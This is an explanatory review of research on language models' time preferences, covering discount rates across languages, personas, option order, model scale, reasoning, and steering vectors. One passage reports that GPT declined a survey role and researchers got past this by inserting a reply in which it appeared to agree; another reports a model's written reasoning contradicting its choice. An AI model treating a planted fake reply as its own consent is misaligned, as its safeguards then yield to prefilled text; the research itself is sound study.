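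Error did not fully explain people's choices. When Enke and colleagues moved both payment dates later by the same amount, participants became more patient, as present bias predicts. This change was unrelated to how unsure participants were, and it did not appear in the atemporal mirrors. The researchers therefore recommend measuring present bias by shifting both dates rather than by the shape of the curve. Tak and colleagues asked language models about suitable pairs of dates, such as today versus two weeks from now, and two weeks versus four weeks from now. But their formula uses only the gap between the dates, so it treats both pairs as the same two-week delay and cannot detect present bias.

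## How much do the answers change with wording, language and assigned persona?

Some language models pick a different option when the same two options appear in reverse order. Others are steadier, and details such as the user's name hardly affect them. Instructions and personas can also make a model look more or less patient, though the effect is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Answers also differ between languages, but the reason is unclear.

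### The same question in 22 languages

Goli and Singh (*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, 2023) ran the first large test of how language affects the answers, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told the model that it was a survey participant earning "tokens", a made-up currency. It could take 1,000 tokens in one month or a larger sum 1 to 36 months after that. The larger sum included interest of 5% to 200% a year. GPT itself translated the questions from English into 21 other languages.

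GPT-3.5 chose the later sum only 22% of the time, and about as often at 5% interest as at 200%, so no discount rate can describe its choices. Goli and Singh concluded that it always considered time before amount, comparing amounts only when the dates were the same. When they offered two sums on the same date, it chose the larger one 74% of the time. If it had followed this rule strictly, it would never have chosen the later sum and would always have chosen the larger sum when the dates matched, so it followed the rule only loosely.

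GPT-4 chose the later sum even less often, 16% of the time, but it did choose it more often when the interest was higher. Goli and Singh could therefore estimate its discount rate and test the economist Keith Chen's 2013 suggestion that having to mark the future in grammar makes it seem more distant, and so makes people less patient. English speakers usually mark the future with "will" or "going to", while German speakers can say the equivalent of "I go to the cinema tomorrow".

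GPT-4's answers fitted this idea, though the gap was small. The 95% confidence interval for its yearly discount rate was 1.72 to 1.95 in the ten languages that mark the future weakly, including German, Mandarin and Japanese, and 1.95 to 2.21 in the other twelve. This means 100 tokens in a year were worth about 35 today in the first group and 32 in the second.

There are several reasons to doubt that grammar caused the gap. GPT-4 chose the later sum 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian, so a few unusual languages could account for a small difference between the groups. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are closely related, so they are not three independent tests. The ranking of languages by patience also differed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it changed again when GPT-4 explained its reasoning before choosing. Differences in translation quality or in the amount of training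 text in each language might matter too.

The unit of payment may affect the answers more than grammar does. When Goli and Singh offered US dollars in English, GPT-4's yearly discount rate was 1.19, far below the range for the group of languages that includes English.

Some human evidence is consistent with Chen's idea. In *Time Preferences Across Language Groups*, Herz, Huber and colleagues compared French and German speakers in one bilingual Swiss municipality, where both groups live under the same institutions and in similar economic conditions. The French speakers, whose language marks the future strongly, were more impatient, and the difference was largest when one payment was immediate. Goli and Singh offered GPT-4 only delayed payments, to avoid present bias, so they did not test the condition where the human difference was largest.

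Comparing speakers of different languages cannot separate the effect of grammar from that of culture. Chen, He and Riyanto, in *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior*, note that direct causal evidence is limited. They designed a test in Chinese, where speakers can include or omit a future marker, so the experimenter can change the marker while keeping the language the same. The same design would work on a language model and would also avoid translation problems.

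Even if GPT-4 reproduced a human difference between languages, it was less patient than people. Its yearly discount rate in Danish kroner was 1.29, while two studies of people in Denmark found rates of 0.25 and 0.28.

Language still affects newer models in other ways. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which Chinese prompts led to more relationship-focused answers and English prompts to more individualistic ones. That study did not examine time preference, and the more recent time-preference studies described below used English prompts.

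### Telling a model to think about the future

A direct instruction should have a larger effect than grammar. Mazyaki and colleagues told 12 models from six companies to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", then asked for their switching point in the eight-question list. They defined the Manipulability of Time Orientation as

average discount factor under the future instruction − average discount factor under the present instruction

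The list could measure discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so the highest possible score was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. The researchers link the two models' success to reasoning ability. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

A score near zero means the two averages barely differ, which can happen whether a model's answers are stable or widely scattered. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial, whatever the prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B gave widely scattered answers to the same question. To interpret the score, we also need to know how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

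The same study assigned the models roles and situations. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a national disaster. But no model's answers depended on whether it was playing someone in Iran, the United States or Europe, and the models distinguished poorly between other human identities, such as a man and a woman.

Mazyaki and colleagues consider this a failure to personalize. That would be a fair criticism if people in these places made different choices in this task, but the paper does not show that they do. It mentions a comparison with human decision-makers without describing who they were. Users may also want a financial assistant to ignore their country or sex, since tailoring advice to either could mean relying on a stereotype.

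### Playing a heroin user

A persona is easier to evaluate when researchers have already measured the people it represents. Kirby and colleagues found that heroin users' discount rate k was about twice that of their comparison group. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to two Qwen models, first with a default persona and then with a heroin user's:

| Respondent | k, default or comparison group | k, heroin user | Ratio |
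|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.0041 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 1.6 |
| People | 0.013 | 0.025 | 1.9 |

The personas changed k in the right direction and by roughly the right proportion, but the levels were far off. Qwen3-4B playing a heroin user was about three times as patient as people who did not use drugs. Because the questionnaire allows only certain values of k, a few changed answers could change k by as much as the personas did.

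The effect was inconsistent when the researchers adjusted the later amounts until the answer changed. With the heroin persona, Qwen3-4B's median k still rose, from 0.018 to 0.033, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.057 to 0.002, so it looked more patient. Qwen3-8B's medians come from only eight or nine questions each.

Qwen3-8B's written reasoning suggests one way this can happen. When it reasoned before answering the original questionnaire, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions, and in one reply it wrote that delaying gratification might help with recovery. It had apparently combined the persona with advice about overcoming addiction, and answered like a patient trying to exercise self-control. So a persona's effect depends on which associations the persona triggers in the model, and these may not match how such people actually choose.

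### Order, labels and irrelevant details

A persona gives a model some reason to answer differently, but the order of the options does not. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models their investment question, which offers $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. They asked each version of the question twice, once with each option first. The table shows how often five of the models chose to wait when the question set no deadline:

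| Model | Sooner option listed first | Later option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly chose whichever option came second. Its overall rate of choosing to wait was 62%, which on its own looks like a moderate preference for the later reward. Averaging over both orders, as many studies do, keeps this order effect from biasing the result in one direction, but also hides it.

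A model that answers one question consistently may not do so on a similar one. The Qwen model in the table was among the steadier ones, but when the question added a deadline of one, two or five years, it nearly always chose the option listed first. It gave the same answer in both orders at most 6% of the time.

Changing the labels from a and b to x and y usually made little difference, although several models became less stable with deadlines of one to five years. The description of the situation mattered more for some models. Across eight versions with different decision-makers, such as an individual, the head of a household or a committee, the share of later choices changed by more than 20 percentage points in some models and hardly at all in others.

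Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, found much more stable answers. They asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum one month to five years later. For each model they found the yearly interest rate that best matched its choices. They also calculated a reliability score, which is 1 if all the model's choices fit that rate and lower the more they depart from it.

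The options appeared in reverse order in half of the trials, so a model that always chose the first option would have a reliability of about 0.5. Fifteen of the 16 models scored at least 0.80, and the other scored 0.75. The order of the options therefore cannot have determined most of their choices.

Fish and colleagues then gave the user one of 36 names and repeated the test on six models. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in the estimated interest rates. The names explained about 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the models differ consistently from one another on this question, but weaker evidence that their answers are stable in general, because a name is a small addition to an otherwise identical prompt.

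### Choosing for itself or for a user

In Fish and colleagues' test, models choosing for a user had yearly discount rates between 3.8% and 11.4%. In Goli and Singh's test, GPT-4 answered as a survey participant and had a rate of around 200%. This difference may be because a model compares the offer with ordinary returns on savings or investments when it handles a user's money, but imitates an impatient person when it answers a survey.

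The two studies can't establish this, because they also differ in other ways. Fish and colleagues used mostly newer models, offered dollars instead of tokens and asked for reasons. They also considered only rates of up to 20% a year, too low to include GPT-4's, although none of their estimates reached that limit.

A direct comparison would give the same model the same sums and dates twice, once as its own choice and once as a request for advice. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) includes a suitable advice question, in which the user describes an offer of money now or later and asks, "What should I choose?" The researchers wrote delays as "in 365 days" where they could, because "in a year" might carry other calendar associations. A difference between the model's advice and its own choice would not necessarily be inconsistent, since people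 can also recommend more patience to others than they show themselves.

### No preference, or a default that context overrides?

One interpretation of these results is that the models have no underlying time preference. On this view, each prompt brings up a different pattern from the training text, and a discount rate only summarizes the answers to one set of questions. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen similarly ask whether such choices come from structured internal representations or surface-level pattern matching.

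The models' explanations of their answers seem to support the first interpretation. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked DeepSeek's model why it had switched at the seventh question, it replied that it had estimated what a typical person would do. When they repeated the task, it switched at the fifth question. But a model's explanation of its answer may be wrong, so the change in the answer is better evidence than the explanation.

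The other interpretation is that a model has a default preference, which context can strengthen, weaken or override. A similar pattern appears when models divide money. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models prefer equal splits, but that changes such as hiding the social context can alter this preference.

A default could exist even if irrelevant details affect the answers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments with different risks and returns. The models ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option or adding a clearly worse third one could change how strongly they preferred one to another. Such a change affects the final choice only when the two options are almost equally attractive.

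The same idea can be applied to time. Suppose the probability of waiting is σ(a + b) when the later option comes second and σ(a − b) when it comes first, where σ turns any number into a probability, a is the model's underlying lean towards waiting, and b is the effect of an option coming second. For Claude Opus 4.7, the percentages in the table give a = 2.8 and b = 0.4, so the lean is about seven times as strong as the effect of order. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a = 0.6 and b = 2.2, so the effect of order is nearly four times as strong as the lean. The calculation is rough because it treats differences between versions of the question as if they were random variation, but it suggests that the relative strength of the two may differ between models.

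A better test would estimate a model's discount rate from one kind of question and use it to predict the model's choices on others. The new questions should vary in format, order and language, and include offers both near the predicted indifference point and far from it. If the model has an underlying preference, the predictions should be accurate for offers far from that point, and most errors should occur near it. If it has no such preference, irrelevant changes should also reverse choices where one option is much better at the model's estimated rate.

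The researchers would then add a persona or an instruction. If the addition modifies a default, a single change in the discount rate, k, should predict the new answers across all the formats. The heroin persona failed this test in Qwen3-8B because it raised k under one method and lowered it under the other.

Existing results allow a rough version of the first test for Claude Haiku 4.5. Fish and colleagues estimated its discount rate at 5.5% a year, with a reliability of 0.82. Someone with that rate should always wait in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' investment question, where waiting returns at least 18% a year. Yet Haiku chose the later option only 23% of the time when it was listed first, so the 5.5% rate does not carry over to that question. This may be partly because Fish and colleagues asked for an explanation with each choice, which could have made Haiku's choices depend more on the amounts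 and less on their order.

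## Do time preferences change with model size, instruction tuning and reasoning training?

There is no good evidence that larger language models are either more or less patient than smaller ones. More capable models have more hyperbolic discount curves and handle deadlines much better, but a model can do both without being more patient. The effect of instruction tuning is unknown, because none of the studies gave the same time choices to one model before and after tuning. Writing out reasoning before answering affects a model's choices, though not always in the same direction. Reasoning training may also affect them, but the models researchers have compared differ in other ways too.

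### Larger models and more hyperbolic curves

Many companies keep the size of their models secret, so researchers often rank models by capability instead. Mazeika and colleagues used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. As scores rose, hyperbolic curves fitted the models' discounting better and exponential curves fitted it worse.

If more capable models merely answered less erratically, both curves should have fitted better, so the shape of the discounting must have changed. But the measure of fit was the average distance between the curve and the data, which does not depend directly on how steep the curve is.

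A worsening exponential fit might mean that the more capable models discount more steeply, although other changes in their answers could have the same effect. Exponential curves fit hyperbolic discounting less well when it is steep. Suppose a model discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.005 per month, so that a dollar in five years is worth 77 cents. An exponential curve with the same value at five years stays within a cent of the hyperbolic one over those five years. With k = 0.1 per month, a dollar in five years is worth 14 cents, and the gap between the two curves reaches 22 cents.

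Comparisons within one model family also show no trend in patience with size. Qwen3-8B looked more patient than Qwen3-4B on Kirby's questionnaire, but less patient when Rios-Sialer and colleagues adjusted the amounts. However, in tests by Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B required a larger premium for a longer wait, while Qwen3-4B did not. Size cannot be the whole explanation for this difference, because the pattern was also clearer in Qwen3-8B than in Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

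More capable models also tend to have more consistent preferences in general. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, and the more capable ones were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The chance of such a cycle was below 1% for the largest models. More capable models also had more similar preferences, which the researchers attribute to overlap in their pretraining data. If time preferences follow the same pattern, large models might converge on similar discount curves, but those curves could be steep or shallow.

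### A question from the textbooks

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, compared models by size and generation. They chose three models from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama): a large model, a smaller one of about the same generation and an older one. The models answered six preference questions, 100 times each. Five were about risk, uncertainty or the framing of a purchase, and one was about time.

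In the time question, models chose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People typically take the $100 today but wait for the $110 when both dates are a month away. GPT-4 chose consistently in all 100 runs. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the typical human answer in all 100, and Llama 3 70B gave it in 93.

Taken at face value, the human answer implies extreme impatience. A hyperbolic discounter who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow must have a k above 0.1 per day, more than 60 times the rate that Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated for a Claude and a Gemini model. But the models that Bini and colleagues tested may have recognized the question, which comes from the 2002 review by Frederick and colleagues, where it is discussed as an example of hyperbolic discounting. Both halves of the question also appeared in the same prompt.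 A model that had learned the example could give the expected pair of answers without being so impatient in general.

Across all six questions, the large models were 23 percentage points less likely than the older ones to give the rational answer according to economic theory, and 27 points more likely to give the typical human answer. They were 33 points less likely than the smaller models to give the rational answer. They also gave the human answer more often than the smaller models, but that difference was not statistically significant. Only one of the six questions was about time, so these averages mainly describe attitudes to risk.

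The two studies also define model size differently. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4. Mazeika and colleagues rank models by MMLU score, which would put GPT-4o (88.7) above GPT-4 (86.5). A trend "with scale" may therefore be a trend with number of parameters, exam performance or release date.

### Meeting a deadline

The clearest improvement in capable models is in how they handle deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 960 versions of their investment question, which offers either $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some versions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. The researchers called a choice coherent if it met the deadline.

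Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year payment in 47% to 53% of these cases because it tended to choose whichever option came first. Raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

Several leading models were coherent 95% to 100% of the time, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and OpenAI's o3.

This is mainly a test of competence, because the correct answer does not depend on time preference. Suppose an investor needs money for a house in two years. A payment in ten years would come too late, so the investor should take the $20,000 whether they discount the future at 100% a year or not at all.

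A model can score high without understanding the deadline. It would be coherent every time if it always took the earliest payment, or if it followed the rule "if there is a deadline, take the earlier option." Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the smaller Claude models relied on a simple two-way rule of this kind, which failed at longer horizons.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 usually chose to wait when there was no deadline, but switched to the $20,000 when there was one. This helps to separate these possibilities, because a model that was simply impatient would not have waited even without a deadline.

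Bini and colleagues found a similar split between competence and preference. They asked six questions about preferences and ten about probability and judgment, most of which had a correct answer. On those ten, large models were 41 percentage points more likely than older ones to answer rationally, and 24 points more likely than smaller ones. On the preference questions, the trend was the opposite. So if models get better at tasks involving deadlines, which also have correct answers, there is little reason to expect their patience to change.

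### Instruction tuning

A researcher could test how instruction tuning affects time preference by giving the same choices to a base model, which has only been pretrained, and to its instruction-tuned version. None of these studies did this, although open models make it possible.

Bini and colleagues suggest that newer models give more human-like answers to preference questions partly because their developers rely more on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their experiment could not test this, because all twelve models had received such training, and the newer ones also had different designs and generally more training data.

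Training a model as an assistant can at least affect whether it will state a preference. Goli and Singh found that GPT sometimes declined to take part in their survey, replying that as an AI language model it had no preferences. To get around this, they inserted a reply in which the model appeared to have already agreed. The discount rates they report therefore describe what the model chose when playing the role of a participant.

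Tuning might make a model more patient by teaching it to give prudent advice, or less patient by teaching it to imitate ordinary people. Bini and colleagues cite a paper by Ouyang, Yun and Zheng on how alignment with human ethical standards shapes models' risk preferences. Evidence about risk is only a rough guide to time preferences, because even if tuning reliably made models more cautious, it could make them either less or more patient. A cautious chooser might take money now in case the later payment never arrives, or might put money aside for an emergency.

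A base model is hard to compare with a tuned one because it continues text instead of answering questions, and may ignore an instruction to choose. Researchers could write the prompt as a document that ends just before the answer, then compare the probabilities the model gives to each option. They would need to use the same prompt for the tuned model and repeat the test with the options in reverse order. Otherwise they could mistake differences in how the models follow the format for differences in patience.

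### Asking a model to reason

A researcher can ask any language model to write out its reasoning before it chooses, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. This changes the text that precedes the answer, but not the model's parameters. Goli and Singh tried it with GPT-4 by telling it to "Think step by step, and explain your decision." They used the same sums, dates and 22 languages as before:

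| Result for GPT-4 | Choice only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Later option chosen | 16% | 34.5% |
| Yearly discount rate, languages that mark the future weakly | 1.72 to 1.95 | 1.21 to 1.37 |
| Yearly discount rate, other languages | 1.95 to 2.21 | 1.30 to 1.47 |

The rates are given as 95% confidence intervals. With reasoning, 100 tokens a year from now were worth about 40 to 45 tokens today, compared with 31 to 37 without it. GPT-4 was still less patient than the people in the studies Goli and Singh cite, whose yearly rates were all below 1. The difference between the two groups of languages was also less clear with reasoning, because their intervals now overlapped.

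Reasoning made GPT-4 respond more strongly to the interest on offer, so part of the change may be that it paid more attention to the amounts. Its explanations also suggest this. Goli and Singh used a statistical method to sort the words in the explanations into topics, and found that GPT-4 wrote less about other ways to invest the money and more about urgent needs when the interest was higher. This makes sense if it was comparing the offer with market returns, because few investments pay 200% a year. It wrote more about risk and uncertainty when the delay was longer.

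These explanations may influence the choice as well as describe it. A language model bases its answer on all the text so far, including what it has just written about investment returns. Goli and Singh compare this to priming in people, whose decisions can also change when they are asked to reflect first. The rate with reasoning is therefore not necessarily closer to GPT-4's "real" preference than the rate without it.

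The order of the reasoning and the choice matters for the same reason. Bini and colleagues also asked for a short explanation, but their answer format put the choice first, so the explanation could not have affected it. Telling models to think of themselves as rational investors made rational answers to the preference questions about 4 percentage points more common. On the three questions about gains, losses and probabilities, adding a four-step procedure for rational choice did not help, and adding a summary of common human errors made rational answers 29 percentage points less common. None of these three questions involved time, so the results suggest only that more guidance does not always make a model more consistent.

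Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning made their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model less patient and their 8-billion-parameter one more patient. They describe the change in the smaller model as greater present bias, but Kirby's questionnaire cannot distinguish present bias from general impatience because every question offers the sooner sum today.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models let the user choose whether they reason before answering. Comparing the two modes isolates the effect of reasoning, because the parameters are the same in both. Tak and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The larger model discounted in an orderly way in both modes, but the premiums it required for a given delay differed. The smaller model did not show an orderly time preference in either mode.

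Reasoning helped much more with risk. Tak and colleagues offered models a guaranteed sum or a gamble and varied the gamble's expected value, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. Without reasoning, how frequently the models gambled often barely changed with the expected value. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B switched sharply to the gamble once its expected value exceeded the guaranteed sum.

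This difference may arise because a model can calculate an expected value from the question alone. For a 60% chance of $50, the answer is $30. A choice between $20 today and $25 in two weeks can't be calculated this way, because the question does not state how much to discount money for a two-week delay. The model has to supply its own discount rate, use an existing one such as a bank's interest rate, or ignore the delay and take the larger sum, which would look like unlimited patience. Tak and colleagues suggest that models may need explicit training on time and opportunity cost, in addition to better general reasoning.

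A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to why it chose to wait, because the model may not follow that reasoning. In one of Tak and colleagues' examples, a Qwen3 model was asked to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It wrote at length about whether an AI could have preferences, concluded that it should reply "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

### Training a model to reason

Reasoning training changes a model's parameters, so it could alter the model's choices even when it answers immediately. Comparing Qwen3 with reasoning on and off cannot detect this, because both modes use the same reasoning-trained parameters. Detecting it requires a comparison with a second model that has not had reasoning training.

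The results of Mazyaki and colleagues seem to support an effect of reasoning training, because the only two models that responded strongly to the instructions about time, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, were reasoning models. DeepSeek-Chat and Grok-3, from the same two companies, did not respond strongly. Size does not explain the result, since Qwen3-235B has nearly 60 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B and neither responded strongly.

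Following such instructions makes the two reasoning models easier to direct, but not more patient by default. The closest evidence about their default comes from a different prompt, which told them to act as an AI agent or assistant. Both chose patiently, and Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that the models regard themselves as future-oriented. But this prompt also assigned a role, as the finance minister prompts did, so the models may have given the answer expected of a good assistant.

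The comparison has other weaknesses. DeepSeek-Reasoner was trained with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, so either might explain the difference. Grok-3-mini is a separate, smaller model, not Grok-3 with extra training. Papers also disagree about which models count as reasoning models. Mazyaki and colleagues do not list Qwen3-4B as one, but Tak and colleagues treat it as one when it reasons before answering. Mazyaki and colleagues also asked every model to return only a number, so the ordinary models could not write out any reasoning. The reasoning models' advantage may therefore have come from reasoning before they answered, without any lasting change in how they value the future.

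Tak and colleagues found evidence against a simple link between reasoning training and orderly time preferences. They tested Olmo3-7B-Think, which is trained to reason, alongside an instruction-tuned version of the same model. A model that discounts future rewards should choose to wait more often as the premium per day of delay increases. The Think model and Qwen3-4B often showed this pattern less clearly than the Llama models, which have no reasoning mode.

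To separate the effects of instruction tuning and reasoning training, researchers would need to compare copies of one model saved after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after reasoning training. Each copy would answer the same questions twice, once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. The researchers would first check that each copy chose the later reward less often as the delay grew and more often as the premium for waiting grew. If reasoning training changes the preference, the reasoning-trained copy should differ from the instruction-tuned copy even when both answer immediately. If they differ only after writing out their reasoning, the training has probably changed how the model works through the question, and its choices may change again when a prompt leads it to consider different reasons.

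## Can steering or fine-tuning change a model's time preference, and does the change carry over to new tasks?

Steering and fine-tuning can both change how a language model chooses between sooner and later rewards. Steering alters the model's internal activity while it runs, and fine-tuning trains it further. In the best test of whether such a change carries over, researchers steered a model using the difference between short-term and long-term answers to general questions, and its choices about money changed a great deal. Other researchers trained agents to keep to a stated budget, and the agents also kept to new budgets and did so on new tasks. But none of these experiments trained a language model with a known discount factor and then tested how it values money received a year later.

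### Where a model represents time

A language model processes text in layers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds to these numbers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for time preference in the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers.

One of the researchers' methods was to train a probe on each layer of the model to tell short-term answers from long-term ones. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's activations. The answers contained no words about time. For example, a question about what an organization should focus on had the answers "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development".

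The probes' accuracy rose from about 80% at the first layer to over 95% around layer 17, and peaked at 99.2% at layer 26. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the high accuracy was not just a result of the large number of activations. The layer 26 probe was also over 95% accurate on a second set of answers that, unlike the first, mentioned dates and deadlines.

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. Suppose a model favours the later payment in prompt A and the sooner one in prompt B. Researchers run the model on prompt B but replace one component's activations with those from prompt A, then measure how far the preference moves:

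recovery = (preference after patching − preference in B) / (preference in A − preference in B)

If the preference score is 2 in A, −2 in B and 1 after patching, recovery is 3/4. Researchers can also patch in the other direction to see how much of the original preference they can disrupt.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched 71 pairs of investment questions. The largest effects came from the attention components of layers 21 and 24, which move information between tokens, and the feed-forward components of layers 31 and 35, which process each token separately. The researchers combined these results with probing and a faster approximation to patching, and located time preference in layers 17 to 35.

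These layers make up about half the model, and they do other things too. Attention in layer 24 also helped the model classify goals as short-term or long-term, a task that involves no preference. A probe on layers 19 to 31 could also predict, with over 95% accuracy, how reliable a chain of reasoning was. The approximation to patching attributed the effect to very many components, each accounting for at most about 1% of it. So the results identify layers involved in time preference, but not a separate part of the model devoted to it.

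Some prompts stated a time horizon, ranging from one second to five centuries. The activations for these horizons formed clusters along a curve, in order of length. As the model processed the markers between the user's message and its own reply, the activations separated into two groups, one for each choice. Although the model can represent a horizon in detail, it doesn't always use it properly. The same model chose a ten-year payment about half the time when a deadline ruled it out.

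### Steering towards the short term

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to find one. The researchers made two copies of each multiple-choice question, one ending with the letter of the short-term answer and the other with the letter of the long-term answer. They recorded the activations at that letter, subtracted the long-term activations from the short-term ones, and averaged the differences over many questions. The subtraction cancels most of what the paired prompts have in common. Adding the resulting vector should make the model favour immediate rewards, and subtracting it should make the model favour later ones.

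They tested this on 50 new questions and also tried system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the short-term answer:

| System prompt | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Favours immediate rewards | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Favours later rewards | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

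The instruction to favour immediate rewards had a larger effect than the vector, and the two together had the largest. Subtracting the vector almost cancelled the instruction's effect.

The researchers also fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat on the short-term answers, then asked it questions without answer options. GPT-4 rated how short-sighted the replies were, on a scale up to 10. The average rose from 1.65 for the original model to 3.50 after fine-tuning, so training on single-letter answers also changed the model's open-ended replies. Adding the steering vector to the original model raised the average to 4.38.

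Fine-tuning a third version on the long-term answers made short-sighted replies rarer, but the model could still produce them. This version scored 0.92 on its own and 6.00 when the researchers added the short-term vector. Adding the same vector to the version trained on short-term answers gave a score of 6.16.

Steering vectors made from the base version of Llama 2 also worked on the chat version. This suggests that the distinction between short-term and long-term comes largely from pretraining, and that later training leaves much of it in place.

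### Why the best layer to read is not the best layer to steer

In Qwen3-4B, Rios-Sialer and colleagues got the best results by steering at layers 19 to 22. At layer 22, their strongest setting multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, enough to raise its probability from 50% to 77%. In open-ended replies, the model wrote about urgent problems when steered towards the short term and about strategy when steered towards the long term. At a slightly higher strength the writing got worse, perhaps because a straight vector only approximates the curve along which the model represents time.

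Steering worked much less well from layer 23 onwards, although the probes were most accurate at layer 26. A likely reason is that the vector has to be added before the model uses the information. Attention in layer 24 had a large effect in the patching tests, and a vector added at layer 22 can influence it, while one added at layer 26 is too late. By layer 26, the model may have mostly made its choice, which would make that choice easy to detect in the activations. Panickssery and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why their vectors became much less effective around layer 17 of Llama 2.

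### From general answers to choices about money

These tests used questions similar to those used to produce the vectors. Michal Mráz and Justin Shenk tried a different kind of question in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used Qwen3-32B, a larger model with 64 layers, and switched off its reasoning.

The researchers made their vector from 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. One question was what to consider when planning an initiative. The short-term answer was what the team could deliver in 30 days, and the long-term answer was what position it wanted in ten years. They averaged the activations over all the words of each answer, then subtracted the short-term average from the long-term one.

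On 100 new questions of the same type, the unsteered model chose the long-term answer 77% of the time. Steering at layer 44 raised this to 93% in one direction and lowered it to 34% in the other. Random vectors of the same length, added as a control, never changed the share by more than 6 percentage points.

Steering at layer 44 changed these choices the most, but this kind of vector separated the answers best at layer 24. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, the best layer for steering came before the best layer for reading. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where to steer, and the gap between the two layers does not follow a fixed rule.

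The researchers then had a user ask the model whether to take one sum now or another later. The later sum was 1 to 100 times the immediate one, and the delay ranged from an hour to ten years. Combining eight ratios, twelve delays and eight payment sizes gave 768 questions for each setting.

For each delay, they estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be before the model would wait. They based this on the share of ratios, measured on a logarithmic scale, at which the model took the money now. A model that took the money now over half of the scale from 1 to 100 would have a multiplier of 10. They then took the geometric mean over the twelve delays, which is the usual average for ratios. With the vector at its strongest setting in layer 40, the results were:

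| Steering | Average multiplier needed to wait | Later sum chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

The effect was largest at long delays. With long-term steering, the multiplier at ten years was about 1.8, which corresponds to a return of about 6% a year. With short-term steering, the model took the immediate sum every time, even when the sum offered in ten years was 100 times as large, a return of about 58% a year. The multiplier was more than 56 times as large with short-term steering as with long-term steering, and the true gap may be even larger because no offer was large enough to make the short-term model wait.

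This pattern is some evidence that the vector changed how the model responded to delay. If it had only made the model prefer whichever option came later, the multiplier should have changed by a similar factor at every delay, at least where it could still fall.

Across the seven layers tested, short-term steering gave an average multiplier 4.55 to 14.46 times as large as long-term steering did. For random vectors added with opposite signs, the corresponding ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69, so they also changed the model's answers, but not consistently in one direction.

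### What the vector might contain

Mráz and Shenk warn that their vector may not represent time alone. Long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and strategic, while short-term ones are more urgent and practical. Adding the vector might therefore make the model's answers more strategic in general, and a preference for waiting could be one result. The money questions make this less likely to be the whole explanation, since both options are plain sums of money, but they do not rule it out. A direct test would use pairs of answers that differ only in their dates, or pairs that differ in abstraction but have the same date.

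The money questions also always mentioned the immediate sum first, so a vector that made the model favour the second option would have seemed to make it more patient. But the order was random in the general questions, and steering still worked.

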